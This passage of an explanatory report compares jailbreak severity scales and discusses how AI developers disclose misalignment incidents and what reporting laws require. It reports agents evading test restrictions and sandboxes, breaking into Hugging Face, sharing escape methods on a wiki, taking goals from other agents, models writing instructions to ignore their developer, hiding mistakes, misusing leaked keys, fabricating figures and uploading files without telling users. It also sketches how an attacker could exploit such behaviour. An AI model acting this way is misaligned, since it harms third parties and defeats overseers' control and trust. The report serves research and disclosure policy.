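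The example also shows that the floor can apply only within a single assessment. If it carried over, Log4Shell's 2021 rating would prevent it from ever reaching zero. Developers would therefore have to reassess old findings as tools improve, and they would have an incentive to do so when the rating was likely to fall.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, news outlets reported a second scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the fuller description. The Forum calls the framework version 1.0, is taking comments until 21 December, and advises against relying on it until then. Kumari adds in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks.

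It has the same four axes under slightly different names, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope together measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The final rating combines the two and runs from low to critical. A jailbreak scores 0 for scope if it works for only one specific action, and 3 if the same technique works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For ease of deployment, 0 means that a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and 3 means that a novice can get an automated attack with little effort.

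The baseline for this score also changes over time. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market or use a model with weaker safeguards, so the capability gain is zero. If the jailbreak produced a better attack than they could buy, the score would be higher. Because the score depends on the alternatives available at the time, a jailbreak that scores 0 in 2026 might have scored higher in an earlier year, and a 0 in 2028 will reflect a different set of alternatives.

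Tom's Hardware notes that the two scales are strikingly similar, though it could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the second. Some differences would affect the rating each gives the same flaw.

| | Anthropic's draft | Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, as Tom's Hardware describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output or significant help to experts | Output comparable to a model running without safeguards |
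| No capability gain | "Informational"; scoring stops | Left to the platform's policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings |
| Role of capability gain | One of four scores in a sum, unless it is zero | A floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores |
| Lowest score for discovery | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Needs great expense, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |

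The Forum's highest score for capability gain, 3, is for a jailbroken model that performs as it would without safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak removes every safeguard from a model that is only slightly better at cyberattacks than existing tools. The capability gain could be 3 by the Forum's definition but would be low by Anthropic's, because the attacker has gained little over existing tools.

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 could still reach 13 out of 16 by scoring 4 on each of the other three axes, assuming all axes have the same range. Under the Forum's framework, the small capability gain would limit the rating even if the technique were public and easy to use. This is probably the better way to rate a widely known jailbreak that adds little capability.

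### When every company uses the others as a baseline

Both scales compare a jailbroken model with what attackers can already get elsewhere, which creates a problem when several companies' models share a weakness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* summarises FAR.AI tests in which an attack that extracted harmful cyber information from Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to develop. If Grok's answers count as already available, a jailbreak of a similarly capable competitor gives attackers no capability gain, and the competitor's developer can rate it zero. SpaceXAI could likewise rate a jailbreak of Grok zero by pointing to another company's model.

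The problem is greatest for a jailbreak that works on every model, as the 2025 patterns that CERT/CC published nearly did. Any one of the eight companies could have argued that an attacker blocked by its model would use another company's. Each company would have been right, but if all of them had acted on that argument, none of the eight products would have been fixed.

Whether this happens depends on what the baseline includes. Anthropic's draft compares the jailbreak with tools and information attackers already have, including "comparable publicly deployed resources". The draft is unclear about whether this means what a competing model does for anyone who asks or what it does once jailbroken. The first reading avoids the problem in most cases. The second is closer to what a real attacker can do, but it makes each company's rating depend on the weakest safeguards in the industry.

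An earlier scoring method treats shared weaknesses in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* comes from Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models. It gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to how many subjects the technique works on, and 30% to the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality:

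score = 10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

If the same jailbreak worked on only two models from one vendor, the score would fall to 5.2. A technique that works across the industry is therefore more serious on 0DIN's scale, while each company may rate it as less serious on the other two. But 0DIN's formula doesn't account for whether the answers help an attacker, so a jailbreak that gets several companies' chatbots to repeat common knowledge could receive a high score.

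### What a shared scale can settle

Companies that refuse to call a jailbreak a vulnerability mostly dispute the label. DeepSeek did so in 2025, and OpenAI's security bounty still separates model safety issues from bugs. With a severity scale, a company can accept a report, rate it CJS-1 and put it behind more urgent work without first deciding which kind of flaw it is.

The case for rating jailbreaks by degree is stronger because no company expects to eliminate them. Anthropic thinks a fully resistant model is probably impossible. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, which is what matters in practice. But if every model has some, a yes-or-no label can't help a company decide what to fix first. And if the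 existence of a jailbreak were enough reason for a government to act, it could act against every model on the market.

Anthropic adds that a shared standard would help developers release capable models more safely and describe risks consistently to governments. It expects disputes like the one in June to become more common as more companies release models with strong cyber capabilities. The history of software security supports the case for a shared standard. According to Resilient Cyber, before CVSS, the common severity score for software vulnerabilities, security teams wasted a lot of effort translating between incompatible ratings.

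A scale would have helped less in the first days of the Fable 5 dispute. To score capability gain, Anthropic had to show that weaker models could reproduce the results, and it worked on the evidence for about two weeks. The government acted on 12 June, three days after the model's release. An official using the draft then would have had to guess the score for capability gain, the most important one, and the draft has no rule for rating a jailbreak while tests are still running.

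People can also misuse a severity score, as they have with CVSS. CVSS rates a vulnerability regardless of whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision procedure based partly on these circumstances. Another system uses data from security companies to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. For jailbreaks of hosted models, most of the comparable data is in conversation logs that only the developers hold.

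Neither jailbreak scale has an axis for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but potentially a disaster in a model that controls a company's production systems. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, which judges severity by consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions rather than by the technique alone. A model's developer can't know everywhere its customers have installed it, so the customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never did this with CVSS.

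A common rubric doesn't end disputes over severity between companies and finders if the companies still assign the scores. Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a framework owned by the companies it rates. It would prefer an independent organisation such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he is partly recommending his own project. AIVSS members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

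### A rating that depends on the disclosure decision

Anthropic proposes to use the CJS scale to decide how quickly it responds to a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using against power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Kumari describes the Forum's framework as also helping organisations identify the most serious weaknesses and prioritise fixes. Anthropic's draft has no publication rule for any severity level, and press accounts of the Forum's framework mention none.

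A total would be hard to add because it would hide the information needed to decide on publication. The example below uses invented scores on the same 0-to-4 axes.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Sensible disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, known only to its finder | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | Keep the method private until there is a fix |
| Moderately useful, already on public forums | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | Warn other developers openly now |

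Both jailbreaks get the same rating and presumably the same repair priority. But publishing the method would lead to many extra attempts with the first and hardly any with the second. A company that used the CJS level to decide whether to publish would make the wrong decision about at least one of them. The four separate scores would be much more useful than the level.

Discoverability is a further difficulty because it depends partly on what the finder decides to do. A jailbreak scores 0 while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum once it is public. In the invented Log4Shell figures, publication alone raised the total from 7 to 11. A company can't use the rating to decide whether to keep a jailbreak confidential, because the rating already depends on that decision.

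The rule makes sense if the rating only sets the speed of repair, because a secret jailbreak is less urgent than one that thousands of people are trying. CERT/CC similarly shortens its embargo when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability. But the rule could also make the most cooperative reporters wait longest. If a finder agrees to stay quiet, the rating falls, and the company may take longer to repair the flaw. If she announces that she will publish next month, the company has to expect a higher rating and has more reason to hurry. CERT/CC avoids this problem for software with a 45-day deadline that doesn't depend on the reporter's patience. Anthropic's draft contains no such deadline.

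The rule also treats jailbreaks alike whether they are hard or easy to find. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find will probably stay secret if its finder keeps quiet, but one found in an afternoon may not, because someone else could find it just as quickly. FAR.AI's random search easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok, so one finder's silence would do little to protect that model. Anthropic's draft appears to give such a jailbreak both a 0, because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, and the maximum score, because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. The draft doesn't say which score takes precedence.

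As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's framework has only part of this problem. Its lowest discovery score is for jailbreaks that take great expense, special access or infrastructure to find, so keeping an easy one secret wouldn't lower its rating. But the highest score still goes to techniques that anyone can look up, so publishing a jailbreak would raise its rating. Assessors could avoid this by scoring separately how hard a technique would be for an independent attacker to find and how widely it is already known. The first score would help a company decide how long an embargo can last, and the second whether there is still a secret to protect.

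The companies have separate arrangements for who should be told. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. A private channel like this would reduce the need for early publication, but Longpre and colleagues saw little sign of such sharing, and a developer outside the Forum would still have to hear from somebody else. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also promised to notify the US government quickly of "significant" jailbreaks and to join a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that a June executive order had set up. It has not said which levels on its scale count as "significant".

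### Failures the scales leave out

Both scales cover only the misuse of models for cyberattacks. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon has no CJS level, although the four axes would mostly apply to it. Anthropic also excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, because it doesn't consider such techniques a cybersecurity risk.

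These scales fit failures without an attacker much less well. An assessor rating GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions on Anthropic's scale would start with capability gain, find none, and stop there. The failure would score CJS-0, "informational", even though it destroyed people's work. The Forum's framework wouldn't be useful here either, although the Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't make a flaw harmless.

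Neither scale is meant to measure this kind of harm, so using one to do so is a misuse. Companies may do it anyway because they have no other score. OWASP's AIVSS, now at version 0.8, has a wider scope that includes agents whose behaviour departs from their instructions. But it also takes its structure from CVSS, including factors for how easily someone can exploit a flaw, and those are difficult to score when the only people involved are users who did nothing unusual.

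## Harmful behaviour that no user prompted

Both severity scales are designed for cases with an attacker, but one of the most serious security incidents of 2026 began without one. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, although nobody had told them to. The agents had exploited vulnerabilities in other companies' software. Those companies needed to be told about the vulnerabilities in private, while other AI developers, who may soon run similar agents, needed to know how the agents had behaved.

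### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for material related to the test. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

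The break-in was a form of cheating, but it didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, which was easy to work out from public material about the test. Some kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI privately reports a vulnerability to JFrog, which makes a package service that the agents had misused |
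| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent had compromised its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in with its own tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, publish their own |

Under its written policy for vulnerabilities in other makers' software, OpenAI prefers to write to the vendor's security address or use a private reporting channel, and by default it does not use public bug trackers. In this case the process went much as CERT/CC would recommend. JFrog heard about the first vulnerability a day after OpenAI's security team had opened an incident, and OpenAI says in its technical report that it helped JFrog reproduce the problems and check the patches. At least one of the vulnerabilities now has a CVE number.

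The report, which describes the vulnerabilities in detail, came out 51 days after JFrog was first notified, close to CERT/CC's 45-day standard. JFrog had at most 38 days' notice of the vulnerabilities that the agents used later in July, because OpenAI did not notice that activity until 19 July.

OpenAI withheld the name of one affected firm, "Organization 1", whose storage service the agents had used through a customer's account. OpenAI found no effect on the firm beyond that account, so the omission probably matters little to the public. It also said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs, the most embarrassing part of the story for the company.

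### What the security response missed

The private report to JFrog went smoothly but did not prevent the break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the package service as a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and those on call advised that the test could continue.

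The package service crashed on 4 July. The security team then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The team blocked the routes the agents had used, revoked their credentials and told JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, but it was also a failure of classification. Closing the route and revoking the credentials would have been a reasonable response to a human intruder who had exploited the package service. Here the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI kept running them. The patch closed one route but did not remove the agents' tendency to look for others.

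The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although some of their colleagues did. A vulnerability report goes to the vendor, but OpenAI seems to have had no equally obvious recipient for a report that its agents were exchanging messages they should not have been able to send. The company has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

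### What outsiders learned from the reports

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the intrusion: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents.

The second of these is the easiest for another developer to check. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. A developer can look for impossible tasks in its own tests and reward models for stopping when they meet one, and this information is no use to an attacker.

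Taking on goals from other agents is different because anyone who can write where such agents read might be able to supply goals too, which makes this failure similar to prompt injection. In one exchange, an agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. OpenAI published the exchange while it was still developing training meant to teach its models to distrust such instructions. The extra risk from publishing it was probably small, since attackers already know about prompt injection and could not reach the research model.

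OpenAI also reported that, in its own measurements after the event, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production set-up. If this is right, an outsider would find it much harder to provoke the behaviour in the product than in the test.

Outside investigators can check claims like this only as far as the company lets them. OpenAI facilitated the review by METR and Redwood. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR still reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, so the tendency was publicly known two weeks before the intrusion.

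Early public accounts are useful, but they also need correcting as more becomes known. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the monitor that also recorded the GPT-5.6 file deletions, attributes the intrusion to an AI malfunction and says that no customer data was stolen. But OpenAI's August report describes agents downloading a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

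### The wiki incident

While the agents were using an internal service as a message board, others were using a public website. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They counted about 1,000 more on other sites. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, some of which referred to OpenAI.

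The agents were working on timed web-research tasks and used the wiki to share answers, sources and methods for getting out of their test environments. The first post dates from 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents put up backups. On 21 June someone browsed the site from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the posts stopped the next day. That is circumstantial evidence that somebody at the company knew about the wiki nearly three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

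The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. A spokesperson told Reuters that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

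OpenAI explained that it had classified the two events differently. It considered the Hugging Face incident a security breach, so it followed its usual incident procedure and went public the day after it made the connection. It considered the wiki incident another example of misalignment, which it had treated "largely as a research question" and described in research papers and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

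The distinction is real, but it was little help in deciding who needed to know. The wiki's operator spent part of June deleting posts by agents he could not identify. If writing to a stranger's website broke OpenAI's rules for its tests, the episode also meets the *FLARE-AI* definition of an incident, for which a breach of policy is enough. But the agents had not broken into anything, and it is hard to name a loss beyond the operator's time. The categories in the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, did not clearly cover the episode.

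Secrecy did not protect much either. While the agents were reading the wiki, a public notice might have attracted people who wanted to feed them false answers or instructions, because outsiders can usually edit a wiki. That risk ended when the posts stopped on 22 June, 75 days before OpenAI confirmed the episode. The escape methods were a better reason for caution, but they had been on a public website all along, and OpenAI did not cite them as its reason.

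The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outsiders came across the edits, which it puts at 15,000, by searching the internet. It describes a pattern in which OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific incidents. Days after declining to disclose the wiki incident, the company reported that its new model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight. Such a general statement alerts other developers to the problem, but researchers can't use it to check how often the behaviour occurs or what triggers it.

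### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. It had often waited until it had several examples to report together, or until it released a new model.

Any employee may now flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review and assign to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the tracks and their deadlines.

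| Track | Kind of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, usually involving third parties | No fixed limit |

Each report covers what happened, any harm it caused and how the company found out. OpenAI may publish before it has finished investigating or fixed the behaviour, and it says it favours transparency when unsure how much a case matters. It may also issue an early notice, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

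These deadlines are meant to stop the company from delaying disclosure until it has a better story to tell, which is a sensible aim after the wiki incident. Unlike CERT/CC's 45 days, they are not meant to allow time for a repair, and six days would be too short for one.

The third track is the weakest part because it has no time limit, yet it covers the cases in which somebody outside OpenAI has been affected and most needs to know. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone there. The wiki incident probably would have too, since it involved another party's website. So the event that led OpenAI to write the framework might have had no deadline under it.

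An employee who thinks the company should publish a case can take it to senior leadership if colleagues disagree. This protects against a cautious middle manager, but it would not have helped with the wiki if Reuters is right that the leadership already knew about it.

A slow first review could also add weeks if the six or 12 days start only after staff have chosen a track. OpenAI's first six reports show how long cases used to wait. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the most recent case on 9 August, 38 days before publication, another on 9 July, and several on 25 May, 114 days before publication. Some of the events dated back to October 2025.

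One of the cases discovered on 25 May appears to be the message board in the package service. If so, the longer of the two deadlines would have required its disclosure by 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. It is impossible to know whether disclosure would have changed anything, but the leaders of the July response would have been much less likely to overlook a message board that their company had just made public.

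### The first six reports

None of the six behaviours began with a user trying to cause it. For the exploitability test, they show that the failure rate in ordinary use is above zero, but not how often someone could cause the failures on purpose. The answers in the right-hand column are judgements based on the published descriptions.

| Behaviour | Could an outsider bring it about? |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra-family model wrote instructions to ignore its developer into its own task summaries | Not directly, but similar text might reach a summary through material the model reads |
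| GPT-5.6 Sol, in training, wrote itself notes to hide mistakes | Perhaps, with hard tasks, but he would gain little |
| A model looked for exposed access keys and used one to get data | Probably, by asking for data that needs a login |
| A model uploaded files to public hosts so that it could cite or search them | Possibly, through a document or web page that someone else's agent reads |
| Agents used an internal package service as a message board | Only with access to that service |
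| Agents working together put a workbook on a public host | Possibly, if he could make their normal way of sharing files fail |

When a job grows too long for a model to keep the whole record in view, the model writes a task summary and continues from it. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which the unreleased model had added text telling itself to disregard its normal limits. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* printed a few lines of one, which read much like the jailbreak prompts that people share online. If the text also works when a user types it in, or when it sits in a file that the model reads, the report contains a method of attack as well as an account of a failure.

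The notes that hid mistakes are closer to a plain accident. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol invented missing historical data and concealed mismatches between versions of a source. This harms the user, who gets a bad answer and no warning. An attacker would have trouble exploiting it, and other developers can start reading their own models' summaries immediately.

In the third case, someone asked for earnings figures for a county in California. The model searched public code on GitHub for API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and used one without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up. A user could try to repeat this by asking for data he has no right to see and letting the model look for a way in. He would gain little, since anyone can search GitHub for keys. But the key's owner, who took no part in the conversation, needs to be told so that he can cancel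 it.

The uploads are the most worrying of the six for an ordinary customer. A user asked a model for a list of large lakes. The model worked out the answer correctly with a short program, then uploaded its file to a public website so that it had something to cite, and didn't tell the user. A list of lakes is harmless, but doing the same with a customer's accounts would leak confidential data. If an outsider could reliably make the agent upload someone's files, this behaviour, reported as misalignment, would also qualify as a prompt injection under OpenAI's safety bounty.

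To reach the message board, the outsider would need a way into OpenAI's internal systems. That barrier isn't always there, since in the wiki case the agents had moved the same kind of exchange to a public site. The shared workbook case resembles that of the lakes. The agents were told to use only local files, but they struggled to share them and put the workbook where anyone with the link could read it.

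Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* lists the questions OpenAI's reviewers ask: what happened, what is still unknown, whether someone outside the company was affected, and whether to publish. The list does not include whether an outsider could cause the behaviour. Reviewers could consider that under the allowance for responsible-disclosure obligations, but someone would have to raise it within six business days.

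### Publishing before a fix

The strongest argument for OpenAI's short deadlines is that other developers run into the same behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in August that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers have also reported models that tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI makes this argument itself, saying that its examples may show other companies what to expect when their systems reach similar capabilities, and may reveal weaknesses in safeguards that they share.

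Publishing details of the incidents also lets outsiders dispute the company's explanation, which they could not have done from a system card that mentioned "unauthorised actions" only in general terms. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, answered that there were two causes: the models had advanced faster than the company expected, and its controls had not been good enough.

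However, others may be able to provoke a behaviour that OpenAI hasn't fixed, and the most useful part of a report can also be the most dangerous. Suppose a model uploads a private file in one task out of 10,000. An attacker who plants a request in documents that 1,000 people's agents will read gets 0.1 files on average. Then he learns that the model does this mainly when it needs a citation and has none, so he writes his request to create that situation. If the model uploads a file in one out of 20 such tasks, the same 1,000 attempts get him 50 files. Another developer would need the same detail about citations to test its own model.

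This argument applies more to some of the six than to others. It applies to the uploads, which might work against someone else's agent, but hardly at all to the notes that hid mistakes. For the message board, it depends on whether outsiders can write to the place the agents use. A rule that let OpenAI withhold every unfixed behaviour would have kept all six private, possibly for years, because nobody has a complete fix for misalignment.

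During the July test, agents that had reached the internet read the published paper and code for ExploitGym and used them to reason about how the graders worked. Future models may likewise read reports on how developers caught earlier ones. OpenAI disclosed that monitors reading the models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which is reassuring and worth publishing. There is a stronger case for withholding the exact patterns that a monitor looks for, though there is no evidence yet that any model has used such a report to avoid detection.

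A more immediate problem is that OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. Employees can ask for publication, but technical staff decide. The company says that the first six cases are an initial set and don't reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers. It also warns that they aren't evidence of how often misalignment occurs. The warning is correct, and not knowing the rate is a serious limitation, because 27 altered summaries could be a large share of the sample or a tiny one. OpenAI's reports would be much easier to assess if they came with a log of every attempt, as the DEF CON reports did.

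### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

Anthropic made a comparable disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face incident. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model. Mythos 5 placed a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

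The two companies' cases should be sorted in a similar way. Other developers can check their own set-ups for a misconfigured test, and describing the mistake gives an attacker very little help. The package was a security matter with identifiable victims. The owners of those 15 systems needed a private warning immediately, whether or not the public ever learned why the package existed.

| Event | Behaviour began | First public account | Source of that account |
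|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's oldest reported upload | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Wiki incident | 24 May 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face |

Only the Hugging Face intrusion became public within days. Hugging Face's security team noticed the break-in and announced it without waiting for the company responsible, which a volunteer who looks after an old wiki can't do. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported such behaviour only months later. Global News notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

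OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI hopes other companies will adopt something similar, and it wants to develop more objective criteria with them, as well as with outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also preparing proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Officials could then compare cases across companies, but the operator of another affected wiki would still depend on the company to tell him.

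## What reporting laws count as an incident or a vulnerability

OpenAI's framework lets the company decide what it publishes, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers or software makers to report certain events to an authority. Each law defines what must be reported, and a company need not report a flaw that falls outside the definition. Most of these definitions describe incidents. Only the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which mainly covers software and connected devices, requires reports of vulnerabilities.

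| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Recipient | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Reports are exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
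| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours in urgent cases, as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Reports are exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm, among others | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Reports are not public |
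| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Filing is confidential, but the maker must inform affected users |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Software vulnerabilities, voluntarily | None | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury | No rule in the order |

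### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
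- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

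Under this definition, whether a jailbreak counts depends largely on what the attacker uses it for. Help with a biological weapon can qualify no matter how closely a person directs the model. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so the developer might have nothing to report if a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot and supervises each step of an attack that does a billion dollars in damage. The definition's phrase "evading the control" of the developer more naturally describes a model that acts against its instructions on its own, though a lawyer could argue that it also covers a jailbroken model.

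The law also excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is close to the test for capability gain in the jailbreak severity scales, except that other foundation models don't count as a source, so a developer could not use a competitor's weak safeguards as an excuse.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is hurt. One of OpenAI's September reports, about an unreleased model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer, shows how hard that trigger would be to apply. The developer would have to decide whether the text was a deceptive technique, whether it subverted any control and whether it demonstrated an increased risk of a catastrophe, and reasonable people could answer no to all three.

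Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only developers' reports. The state's form must ask for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form need not ask about the method of attack or whether it works on other companies' models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

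New York first passed a broader bill. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, reportable safety incidents could have included alarming behaviour by models, and penalties could have reached $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise in New York Legislature's *A. 9449* uses California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

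New York legislators won a shorter reporting deadline. California's law and Governor Hochul's proposal both gave companies 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York's law gives developers 72 hours, which can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a developer has strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March, its New York report is due on 4 March and its California report, on Route Fifty's reading, on 4 April. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

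### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
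- serious harm to property or the environment.

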